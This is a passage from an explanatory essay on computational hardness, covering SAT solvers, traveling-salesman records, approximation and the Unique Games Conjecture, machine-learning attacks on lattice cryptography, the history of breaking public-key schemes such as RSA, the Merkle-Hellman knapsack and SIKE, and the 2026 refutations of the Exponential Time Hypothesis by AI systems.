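The number of variables is therefore a poor predictor of difficulty. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to prove that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is colored red or blue, some a, b and c with a² + b² = c² must all have the same color. Their formula had fewer than 7,000 variables, but the computation took two days on 800 processor cores.

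Clause learning can fail on even smaller formulas. The claim that 20 pigeons fit into 19 holes, one to a hole, takes only 380 variables to write down. Clause learning refutes formulas by a rule of inference called resolution, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of resolution steps needed to refute claims of this form grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. His proof limits only resolution, since the problem is easy to solve by counting the pigeons and holes.

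Random formulas lack the structure of industrial ones, and their difficulty depends on the number of clauses per variable. A solver soon finds one of the many solutions to a formula with few clauses per variable, and it runs into contradictions early when there are many clauses. In 1992 David Mitchell, Selman and Hector Levesque reported that random 3SAT formulas were hardest between these extremes, near the point where half of them have a solution. Physicists later calculated that for large formulas this point is at about 4.27 clauses per variable.

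A simpler estimate puts the threshold at r = 5.19 clauses per variable, where the expected number of solutions, 2ⁿ × (7/8)^(rn), falls to 1. At r = 4.27 the expected number is still about 2^(0.18n), because a few formulas have vast numbers of solutions and raise the average, while a typical formula is close to having none.

Near the peak, finding a solution is much easier than proving that none exists. In 2002 a method from statistical physics, survey propagation, solved random formulas with a million variables at about 4.2 clauses per variable. Around the same time, Olivier Dubois and Gilles Dequen considered it a milestone to prove that 700-variable formulas near the peak had no solution.

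Solvers are still improving, now with help from AI. The annual SAT competition gives each solver 5,000 seconds per formula. In 2025 researchers at Nvidia reported that AI agents had rewritten existing solvers to outperform the human-written winners of that year's competition. These gains are separate from the 3SAT algorithm of October 2026, which improves the worst-case guarantee.

### A shortest tour of 85,900 points

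The traveling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, and it is NP-hard. A list of 85,900 cities allows about 10 to the power 386,500 tours. In 2006 David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and colleagues nevertheless found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no other is shorter. The computation took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

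Their program, Concorde, gives each pair of cities a variable that is 1 if the tour goes directly from one to the other and 0 if not. It then allows fractions and requires only that the variables at each city add up to 2. Linear programming quickly finds the shortest solution to this relaxed problem, and no tour can be shorter than that. If the solution is not a tour, for example because it consists of several separate loops, the program adds an inequality that every tour satisfies and this solution violates, and solves the problem again. The lower bound rises with each round. When adding inequalities stops helping, the program splits the problem into cases, and it finishes when the bound equals the length of the best known tour.

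In 2025 Cook and three colleagues used the same approach to find the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, which would take 178 days. For a list of 1.9 million places around the world, nobody has proved a tour optimal, but the best one found so far is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible.

### Why natural proteins are easier than the theory suggests

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. In one simplified model, the chain lies on a grid, some of the amino acids repel water, and the best fold has the most pairs of water-repelling amino acids next to each other. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the best fold in this model is NP-hard. Yet many real proteins fold in less than a second. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones in an international blind test with a median error of about one ångström, roughly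 the width of an atom. DeepMind and its partners have since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

Natural selection explains much of the difference. A protein that folds slowly, or into several competing shapes, is usually of little use to a cell, so evolution tends to keep sequences whose internal forces mostly favor the same shape. A random chain would typically have many folds of similar energy.

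Selection also left evidence that a program can learn from. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a compensating mutation in the other. AlphaFold 2 compares related proteins from many species to see which positions change together, and its accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences. It also learned from well over 100,000 structures measured in laboratories. None of this would help with a chain designed to encode a hard logical formula. A cell would probably fail to find the best fold of such a chain too, since even natural proteins sometimes misfold, as in prion diseases.

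### When a good answer is enough

People often don't need the best answer. The Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard* gives the example of a chip designer who would be content with a design that is "simply pretty good". How closely an efficient algorithm can approximate the best answer depends on the problem. Sanjeev Arora showed in 1996 that a polynomial-time algorithm can come within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour of cities on a flat map. For some other problems, getting closer to the best answer than a certain limit is NP-hard.

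The standard example is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Tossing a coin for each point separates half the links on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a polynomial-time algorithm that separates, on average, at least 0.878 times as many links as the best division.

Their algorithm gives every point a direction in a high-dimensional space. Each link scores (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the directions of its two ends, so the score is 1 for opposite directions and 0 for identical ones. Semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming, efficiently finds the directions with the highest total score. A random plane through the center then divides the points into two groups, and it separates the ends of a link with probability θ/180°. This probability is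 always at least 0.878 times the link's score, and the ratio is lowest when θ is about 134°.

For example, take five points linked in a ring. Any division into two groups leaves at least one link uncut, so the most that can be cut is 4. The algorithm can place neighboring points 144° apart, which gives each link a score of 0.905 and a total of 4.52. The random plane then cuts each link with probability 0.8, or 4 links on average. The total score is higher than any division can achieve, and this kind of gap limits what the algorithm can guarantee.

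For decades nobody knew whether a better algorithm existed. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) gives 16/17, about 0.941, as the lowest ratio that theorists had shown to be NP-hard to exceed. That left the ratios between 0.878 and 0.941 open.

### The Unique Games theorem

In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture about unique games that would close such gaps. A unique game is a list of constraints on pairs of variables, in which the value of one variable determines the value of the other. The survey *Hardness of Approximation* uses equations such as x₁ − x₂ = c. If all the constraints can hold at once, a solution is easy to find. An algorithm picks a variable, tries each of its possible values, and follows the constraints to get the values of the others.

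Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard when even a few constraints have to fail. More precisely, the conjecture is that for every ε > 0, there is some number of possible values for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where a share 1 − ε of the constraints can hold from games where at most a share ε can. With ε = 0.01, the algorithm has to distinguish games where 99% of the constraints can hold from games where at most 1% can. Earlier work had proved a weaker version, in which the algorithm has to distinguish about 50% from ε.

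Theorists had already shown that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing a ratio above 0.878 for Max-Cut is NP-hard. *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP* (Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that Prasad Raghavendra extended this result to every problem that asks for as many constraints of a fixed type as possible to be satisfied. If the conjecture is true, a basic form of semidefinite programming gives the best ratio that any polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee for each of these problems, unless P = NP.

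OpenAI published a proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, in a large release of mathematical results from an internal model. The average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, counts 475 files in the Lean version of the proof and notes that the conjecture came up as a subgoal while the model was working on a different question.

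The proof reduces 3SAT to unique games. Its main new ingredient is a way of encoding values, combined with a pattern of random noise. The noise rarely changes what a correctly encoded value decodes to, so a satisfiable formula produces a game in which nearly all constraints can hold. But the noise disturbs other encodings enough that an earlier theorem still applies, so an unsatisfiable formula produces a game in which few constraints can hold. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, quoted by Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*, described the encoding as "alien craziness". She also found that OpenAI had proved the optimal hardness results for Max-Cut and all constraint problems without using the conjecture.

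According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own after rumors of the proof reached Dor Minzer at MIT on September 11. Fei and colleagues proved a related conjecture of Khot's, which has consequences for coloring a network so that linked points get different colors. Finding such a coloring with any fixed number of colors, such as 1,000, is NP-hard even if three colors are enough for the network. Theorists had previously shown this only for up to five colors. The best known algorithm uses slightly fewer than n^0.2 colors for n points, or about 16 for a million points if constant factors are ignored.

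Brakensiek and colleagues studied how to satisfy as many clauses of a formula as possible. When all clauses have length three, a random setting satisfies 7/8 of them on average, and Johan Håstad had proved that guaranteeing more is NP-hard even if the whole formula is satisfiable. A random setting does worse on formulas that mix short and long clauses, because it satisfies only half of the one-variable clauses. Brakensiek and colleagues constructed mixed formulas for which semidefinite programming overestimates the best result by more than it does for the five-point ring. Now that OpenAI has proved the Unique Games Conjecture, these formulas imply that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of 0.8734 unless P = NP. The best ratio anyone has rigorously proved is 0.7968.

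So accepting approximate answers does not always make a hard problem easy. If P ≠ NP, a superintelligence cannot have a fast algorithm that always beats a ratio of 0.878 for Max-Cut. It could still do better on most of the networks it encounters, since these results also concern the worst case. Xie notes that the size of the games in OpenAI's reduction grows as a power of the formula's length, with an exponent that is itself a tower of powers. If the exponent were only 1,000, a formula of length 10 would become a game of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The reduction therefore provides no direct evidence that any game small enough to write down is hard.

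Approximation also doesn't help much against a well-designed cipher. Decrypting with a key that has one wrong bit usually produces noise, which doesn't indicate how close the key was.

### Networks that learn parities

Neural networks learn by making many small improvements, so they have trouble with problems that give no partial credit. Parity is the simplest example. Each input is a string of n random bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of k secret positions contain a 1. If k is 3, a learner that has found two of the secret positions still predicts no better than chance.

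In 2022 Boaz Barak and colleagues trained several kinds of network on such problems. With n = 50 bits and k = 3 secret positions, there are 19,600 possible sets. The networks' accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Before the jump, the weights on the right positions were slowly growing, which suggests that the networks were not guessing at random. The number of training steps grew roughly as nᵏ, which is close to the minimum for any method that learns only from approximate averages over the data.

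Gaussian elimination can find 500 secret positions among 1,000 bits from a little over 1,000 examples, because each example is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. A laptop can do this in under a second, while standard training would have no realistic chance. Changing the training data helps, as it did for the single neuron that learned from intermediate steps. In a paper presented in 2025, Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved that a simple transformer, the type of network behind language models, can learn a parity in one training update if the data include the parities of smaller groups of positions.

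Noise makes parity hard for elimination too. Elimination adds equations together, and if 10% of the answers are wrong, the advantage over guessing is multiplied by 0.8 for each equation in the sum. After 50 equations, only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of it remains. Cryptographers rely on the assumption that noisy parities are hard to learn, and encryption based on a version of the problem with larger numbers now protects much of the internet's traffic.

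### Networks against lattice cryptography

In the learning with errors problem (LWE), an attacker tries to recover a secret list s of n numbers. The attacker sees many random lists a, each with a number b. The number b is the remainder when a·s + e is divided by a fixed number q, where a·s is the sum of the products of matching entries and e is a small random error. For example, if q = 17, s = (1, 0, 1), a = (5, 11, 14) and e = 1, then a·s + e is 20 and b is 3. Gaussian elimination would recover s if there were no errors, and ordinary linear regression would recover it if the attacker saw a·s + e itself instead of the remainder.

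LWE differs from industrial satisfiability in that users can generate hard instances at random, provided certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. Oded Regev proved that solving random LWE instances is at least as hard as solving those lattice problems in the worst case with a quantum computer, and later work proved versions for ordinary computers. These theorems are asymptotic, however, and designers often choose smaller or simpler secrets to save time.

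*SALSA* (Wenger, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a transformer could recover simple secrets by training it to predict b from a, using millions of examples with the same secret. Even a partly trained network can reveal the secret, because changing an entry of a should change the prediction if the matching entry of s is 1 but not if it is 0. The attacker can then check a guess for s by subtracting a·s from b for many examples. With q = 251, the remainders have a standard deviation of about 3 if the guess is right and about 72.5 if it is wrong.

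This worked for binary secrets with up to 128 entries, but only if three or fewer of them were 1. There are 341,376 ways to choose three of 128 positions, so an ordinary program could have tried them all. When the secret's entries could be any number below q, the networks failed to learn in more than two dimensions.

Later versions first applied lattice reduction, the standard mathematical tool for attacking LWE, which shrinks most entries of each list a. This also reduced the number of original examples needed to a realistic 4n. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) compared the resulting attack with others on Kyber, the lattice-based encryption scheme that the US government standardized in 2024. The tests kept the dimensions of Kyber's smallest version but used secrets with very few nonzero entries. SALSA and an attack without a neural network,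 Cool and Cruel, both recovered secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero entries in 28 to 36 hours. A classical attack that looks for one unusually short vector in a lattice had recovered nothing after 1,100 hours. But a real Kyber secret of this size has 512 entries, about 352 of them nonzero on average.

In the latest version of SALSA, from April 2026, Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on up to 400 million examples and showed it many of them repeatedly (*Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*). The table gives the largest number of 1s in any binary secret that each attack recovered.

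| Entries in the secret | Bits in q | 2026 network | Earlier networks | Cool and Cruel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12 | 14 | 8 | 12 |
| 256 | 20 | 70 | 33 | no figure |
| 512 | 28 | 12 | no figure | 12 |
| 512 | 41 | 75 | 63 | 60 |

A larger q makes the problem easier, and Kyber's q has 12 bits. In that setting the network recovered only two more 1s than Cool and Cruel. Exhaustive search could not have found the secrets with seventy-five 1s, which would have taken about 10⁹¹ attempts. But lattice reduction had already removed much of the difficulty. With 256 entries and a 20-bit q, it leaves only 34 positions that are hard to recover, and there are only about 18 million ways to place eight 1s among them. Each network trained on one graphics processor for about five days, while preparing the reduced data took around 42 million processor hours. *TAPAS* (2025) offers ready-made LWE data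 sets for testing new attacks.

These experiments support avoiding very sparse secrets, which some designers prefer because they make computing on encrypted data faster. The experiments are weak evidence that Kyber is secure. Until 2026, SALSA's networks had not recovered any secret with more than three 1s in the positions that lattice reduction leaves hard. Alfarano and colleagues raised that limit to eight, mainly with more data and repetition. The earlier limit came from the training method, and nobody knows how much of the present limit does too.

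## The record of human attacks on hardness assumptions, 1976 to 2025

People have attacked the assumptions behind public-key cryptography since 1976, far longer than anyone has trained neural networks to do so. Before that year, every published cipher required two parties to share a secret key in advance. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman then showed how strangers could agree on a key over a line that anyone can tap.

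Both parties start from a public prime and a public base, say 29 and 2. Alice picks the secret exponent 5 and sends the remainder of 2⁵ on division by 29, which is 3. Bob picks 12 and sends the remainder of 2¹², which is 7. Alice raises 7 to the 5th power, Bob raises 3 to the 12th, and both get the remainder 16, because both have computed 2⁶⁰. An eavesdropper sees only 3 and 7. For a well-chosen prime of several hundred digits, the only known way to find the shared number is to compute a discrete logarithm. The lecture slides *The Number Field Sieve; Introduction* note that no one knows whether finding the shared number is as hard as computing a discrete logarithm.

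Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed with RSA in 1977. By the end of 2025, nobody had published a way to break either system on ordinary computers at the recommended key sizes, but those sizes had grown much larger.

### The 40-quadrillion-year estimate

In August 1977, RSA's inventors offered $100 in *Scientific American* to anyone who could read a message encrypted with a 129-digit number. Rivest had estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number of this kind would take at least 40 quadrillion years on a machine that performed a billion modular multiplications a second. Atkins, Graff and colleagues factored the number in April 1994 and used the decrypted message as the title of their paper, *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*. About 600 volunteers had run their program on more than 1,600 machines for just over seven months.

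Atkins and colleagues suspect that Rivest miscounted the zeros and that the 1977 figure should have been 4 quadrillion years. His larger mistake was assuming that factoring algorithms would not improve. An algorithm from the 1980s, running on the same imaginary machine, would have had a fair chance of factoring the 129-digit number in two months, 240 quadrillion times faster than he estimated.

### How the sieves work

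The volunteers used the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance invented in 1981. It factors a number N by finding two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. For N = 2,231, 53² leaves a remainder of 578, or 2 × 17², and 59² leaves 1,250, or 2 × 5⁴. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 850². The product 53 × 59 leaves a remainder of 896, so N divides 896² − 850², which equals (896 − 850) × (896 + 850), or 46 × 1,746. The largest number that divides both 46 and 2,231 is 23, and 2,231 = 23 × 97.

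For a large N, the program collects squares whose remainders are products of small primes. It then looks for a set of remainders in which every prime appears an even number of times in total, so that their product is a square. Gaussian elimination finds such a set, just as it finds the secret positions in a parity problem. For the 129-digit number, the team used about 524,000 small primes and collected 8.4 million relations. Elimination took 45 hours and produced 205 suitable combinations. Each had a 50% chance of revealing the factors, and the fourth one tried did.

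The number field sieve, which John Pollard and others developed from 1988, is faster for large numbers. The slides *Sieve-based factoring* explain that the quadratic sieve has to split numbers about as large as √N, and such large numbers rarely consist of small primes alone. The number field sieve does part of the work in a second number system, built from the root of a polynomial, which lets it use much smaller numbers. The expected running times, which rest on plausible but unproved assumptions, are

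- quadratic sieve: exp[(1 + o(1)) × (ln N)^(1/2) × (ln ln N)^(1/2)]
- number field sieve: exp[(1.923 + o(1)) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

where o(1) is a term that shrinks toward zero as N grows. For trial division, the expression in the brackets would be a multiple of ln N, and for a polynomial-time algorithm it would be a multiple of ln ln N. The quadratic sieve lies halfway between the two, and the number field sieve is closer to polynomial time. Both run in subexponential time.

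Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 2¹⁴⁶ steps with the quadratic sieve and 2¹¹⁷ with the number field sieve, if we ignore the o(1) terms. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) warns that the o(1) term can hide any polynomial speedup or slowdown, so these figures are rough.

### Factoring records, and what made them possible

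The table uses figures from Pomerance, in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, up to 1994 and from LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* after that.

| Year | Decimal digits | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 20 | Various |
| 1980 | 50 | Continued fractions |
| 1990 | 116 | Quadratic sieve |
| 1994 | 129 | Quadratic sieve |
| 2005 | 200 | Number field sieve |
| 2009 | 232 | Number field sieve |
| 2019 | 240 | Number field sieve |
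| 2020 | 250 | Number field sieve |

Factoring the 250-digit number RSA-250 took about 2,700 core-years, including 2,450 for sieving, according to LORIA's announcement. A core-year is one processor core running for a year.

The record stood until September 2026, when Eric Lu factored RSA-260. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, had expected RSA-260 to require about three times the resources of RSA-250. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis used Claude to factor the 270-digit RSA-896 (Ivezic, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026). The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes these records to faster engineering and estimates that a 2,048-bit key is still about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896.

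Records usually combine improvements in algorithms and hardware, so their contributions are difficult to separate. Boudot and colleagues separated them for one stage of a related computation, the sieving used to find discrete logarithms. In 2016 another team had computed a discrete logarithm for a 768-bit prime, spending about 4,000 core-years on sieving. Boudot and colleagues tested their own program on identical processors with a 795-bit prime, which should have made the problem 2.25 times harder, and found that sieving would take about 3,100 core-years. Adjusted for difficulty, better software and settings had therefore reduced the computation needed for this stage by a factor of about 2.9 in roughly three years.

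Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that better algorithms had generally contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware in six fields, including factoring. The major algorithmic gains in factoring came before the mid-1990s, and the main formula for the number field sieve has barely changed since, while hardware has kept improving. In 1994, Atkins and colleagues thought they had probably seen the last big factorization by quadratic sieve, but in July 2026 Heinrichs and Januszewski used the method on graphics processors to factor a 512-bit number (*cuda-mpqs*, 2026). With newer software, a single desktop computer can factor a key of that size in about 30 hours, as Matthew McPherrin did with two certificate keys from the 1990s (TLDR, 2026).

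Some attacks on RSA avoid factoring. A 2007 method forges signatures without recovering the private key. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, describes a new implementation that forged 1,024-bit signatures in 1,380 core-years. The method works only on signatures without the usual formatting, and it still takes subexponential time.

### Merkle and Hellman's knapsack

Attacks broke other schemes completely. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a public-key system based on the knapsack problem of finding which numbers on a list add up to a given total. This problem is NP-hard, and factoring probably isn't, so the system might have seemed safer than RSA.

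Some lists are easy, however. In the list 2, 3, 6, 13, each number is larger than the sum of those before it. A sum of 21 must include 13, because the other numbers add up to only 11. The remaining 8 must include 6, because 2 and 3 add up to only 5, and that leaves 2. The owner of a key starts with an easy list and disguises it, for example by multiplying each number by 17 and taking the remainder on division by 31. This gives the public list 3, 20, 9, 4. A sender encrypts the bits 1011 as 3 + 9 + 4 = 16. To decrypt this, the owner multiplies 16 by 11 and takes the remainder on division by 31, which undoes the disguise and gives 21, a sum from the easy list.

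In 1982 Shamir found a polynomial-time attack on the basic Merkle-Hellman knapsack cryptosystem. The attacker needs some multiplier and modulus that turn the public list back into an easy one, and can compute them from a few of the public numbers. Merkle offered $1,000 for breaking a version that disguised the list several times, and Ernest Brickell won the prize about two years later. The general knapsack problem is still NP-hard, but the scheme used only lists with a hidden easy form.

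### SIKE

In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH, a replacement for Diffie–Hellman that was meant to resist quantum computers. Its public data include elliptic curves, which are defined by a certain kind of cubic equation. The secret is a map from one curve to another, made up of many small steps. According to *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023), the number of operations in the best earlier general attack was about the fourth root of the scheme's prime. For the smallest version of SIKE, the encryption system based on SIDH, that is about 2¹⁰⁸ operations.

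On July 5, 2022, the US standards agency NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its search for quantum-resistant encryption. Later that month, Castryck and Decru posted a program that broke the smallest version of SIKE in about 62 minutes on one processor core, or roughly 2⁴³ processor cycles. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, gives a time of about 20 hours for breaking the largest version. An improved program in Castryck and Decru's paper broke the smallest version in ten minutes.

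To agree on a key, SIKE's users also had to publish where the secret map sends certain points. The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC* reports that the attack combines this information with a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997. The attacker guesses a few steps of the map and uses the published points to join two curves into a more complicated surface. If the guess is right, a known series of transformations splits the surface into two curves again, which almost never happens after a wrong guess. The attacker can therefore confirm one small part of the secret before guessing the next, instead of guessing the whole secret at once.

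Kani's theorem was 14 years old when Jao and De Feo proposed SIDH, but nobody published the connection for another eleven years. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* recounts that two groups then found it independently. The attack did not affect the four schemes that NIST had already selected, because they use different mathematics.

### The lattice attack of April 2024

*Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024), posted on April 10, 2024, announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of learning with errors. Combined with Regev's reduction, the algorithm would have approximated the length of the shortest nonzero vector in any n-dimensional lattice to within a factor of about n^4.5. Aaronson (2024) explains in *That IACR preprint* that the best factor known for any polynomial-time algorithm, ordinary or quantum, was exponential in n. Chen's algorithm would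 have removed much of the reason to trust the main lattice-based cryptosystems, though it would not quite have broken them.

Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error, and Chen withdrew the claim within about a week. Schneier (2024) quotes the withdrawal note in *new lattice cryptanalytic technique*. No theorem ruled out the kind of algorithm Chen claimed, so specialists could test the claim only by checking the argument line by line. *Exact Coset Sampling for Quantum Lattice Algorithms* (2025) builds on parts of Chen's method, but under explicit assumptions.

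### Shor's algorithm

Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm did hold up. It turns factoring into finding how often a sequence repeats. For example, to factor 91, one can divide the powers of 3 by 91. The remainders are 3, 9, 27, 81, 61, 1, and then the same six again, so the period is 6. Since 3⁶, which is 27², leaves the remainder 1, 91 divides a difference of two squares, as in the quadratic sieve. Here the difference is 27² − 1², or 26 × 28. 91 shares the factor 13 with 26 and the factor 7 with 28. If a base gives no useful factors, one tries another.

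For a 2,048-bit key, the period typically has hundreds of digits, so no ordinary computer could list the sequence. A quantum computer can put a huge range of exponents into superposition and compute all their remainders at once. Measuring the remainder leaves only exponents spaced one period apart. The quantum Fourier transform then makes the amplitudes nearly cancel everywhere except at values that depend on the period. An ordinary computer can usually work out the period from one or a few measurements.

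The same method computes discrete logarithms, including those on elliptic curves. Elliptic-curve cryptography replaces multiplication in Diffie–Hellman with a way of adding points on a curve. Nobody has found a useful equivalent of small primes among these points, so the sieves don't work. On an ordinary computer, the best known attack on a well-chosen 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ operations, and RSA needs keys of about 3,072 bits for comparable security. On a quantum computer, the shorter elliptic-curve keys are easier to break, so which problem is harder can depend on the type of computer.

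Estimates of the hardware needed have fallen quickly. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, calculated that 20 million noisy qubits could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in eight hours. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, reduced the number to under a million, with a running time of less than a week. Most of those qubits only correct errors, and the algorithm itself uses about 1,400 error-corrected ones. For 256-bit elliptic curves, a design for machines that use single atoms as qubits needs fewer than 10,000 physical qubits if it can run for nearly three years, or about 26,000 for ten days. On real quantum hardware, the largest number factored with Shor's algorithm is 21, according to *Is RSA broken?*

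### What survival shows

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001 after a public competition, has one of the best records of resisting attack. Its 128-bit version scrambles each block of data in ten rounds of substitution and mixing. Cryptanalysts have found attacks on seven-round versions that are faster than trying every key. For the full version, the best attacks published by the end of 2025 still needed about 2¹²⁶ operations, about a quarter as many as trying every key would take. The older standard, DES, lost its security mainly because its key had only 56 bits. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another.

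Cryptographers have more often broken problems with rich algebraic structure. Examples include the knapsack, SIKE and the signature scheme Rainbow, which reached the final round of NIST's competition before Ward Beullens broke its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop in 2022. The history of Robert McEliece's 1978 encryption system gives more direct evidence. The system hides a message among deliberate errors that only the key's owner can correct. The original design, with larger keys, remains unbroken. Several cryptographers tried to shorten its keys by using error-correcting codes with more regular patterns, and others broke many of those variants.

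The pattern has exceptions. Hash functions have little algebraic structure, yet researchers found collisions in the widely used MD5 in 2004 and SHA-1 in 2017. RSA and Diffie–Hellman are highly structured and remain unbroken on ordinary computers, though they need long keys because sieve algorithms exploit that structure. The schemes have also received unequal attention, since far more people have tried to break RSA than SIKE.

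The public record also leaves out secret work. Mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ had invented equivalents of RSA and Diffie–Hellman by 1974, and the agency kept this secret until 1997. Someone could likewise have found an attack and kept it secret.

A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of how likely a scheme is to be broken, based on how long it has survived. If every possible value of the yearly chance of a break seemed equally likely at the start, a scheme that has survived n years has a 1 in n + 2 chance of being broken in the next. That chance is 8% for SIKE's underlying scheme after 11 years and 2% for RSA after 48. The rule gives almost no weight to the possibility that a scheme is unbreakable, and it assumes that attackers work equally hard every year. If they instead did as much work in one year as in the previous 48,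 whether through more people or AI, the rule would put RSA's chance of being broken that year at about half.

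## The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a much more specific limit on 3SAT than P ≠ NP. It holds that, for some constant c above 1, no algorithm can solve every 3SAT formula with n variables in fewer than about cⁿ steps. No one had refuted it in 27 years, so by Laplace's rule it had about a 3% chance of being refuted in the next year. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it.

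Trying every setting of the variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026), an algorithm from 1985 reduced the base from 2 to the golden ratio, 1.618. By 2019 the base was down to about 1.307, which for 100 variables means 4 × 10¹¹ steps instead of 10³⁰. Under the hypothesis, the base could keep falling, but never below some fixed number above 1. The hypothesis implies P ≠ NP but is a stronger claim, since an algorithm that took 2^√n steps would refute it and still be far from polynomial.

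Impagliazzo and Paturi also considered k-SAT, in which each clause may contain up to k variables. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that the best possible base approaches 2 as k grows. That is, for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

### Lower bounds that depended on the hypothesis

Reductions from 3SAT extend the limit to other problems. A standard one turns a formula with s variables and clauses into a network with a number of points proportional to s. The network can be colored with three colors, with linked points colored differently, exactly when the formula has a solution. If 3SAT takes exponential time, so does three-coloring. For networks drawn without crossing links, the usual reductions need about s² points because each crossing requires extra ones, so the limit for n points is 2 to a multiple of √n.

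The strong form of the hypothesis gave limits for problems that computers already solve in polynomial time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding, among n lists of 0s and 1s, two lists that never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing all pairs takes about n² steps, and the strong form implied that no algorithm could find such a pair in n^1.99 steps. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of lower bounds based on the original hypothesis at "hundreds if not thousands".

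### Two refutations

OpenAI announced its refutation on October 26, and Anthropic published its own within about a day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens (about ten million words) and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

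Both algorithms count the settings that satisfy a formula, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any. Apart from a polynomial factor, both take

2^(O(n × log log n / √log n))

steps, or 2^(O(n/√log n)) if the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n. Divided by n, these exponents shrink toward zero as n grows, so for every c above 1 the running time eventually drops below cⁿ. The algorithms work for any fixed clause length, so they refute the strong form too. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* That bound is also subexponential.

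OpenAI asked Impagliazzo, Paturi and the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to examine the result, and the three invited colleagues to join them in an open letter, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (Alkan, 2026) reports that they had not published a verdict by November 7. By then, volunteers had rerun both companies' Lean proofs with independent checkers, and outside researchers had proved in Lean that the results carry over from each company's model of a computer to a standard one. The examiners still had to agree that the formal definitions match the textbook hypothesis and to check OpenAI's sharper bound.

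Mathematicians have since found simpler proofs. Shiva Kintali's version of OpenAI's argument gives, for every ε > 0, an algorithm that takes 2^(εn) steps times a polynomial. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to explore approaches and formalize sketches.

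### How OpenAI's algorithm splits a formula

If a formula with 100 variables consisted of two unrelated halves of 50 variables each, one could count the solutions of each half and multiply the counts. This would take 2 × 2⁵⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split like this, because many clauses connect any two halves.

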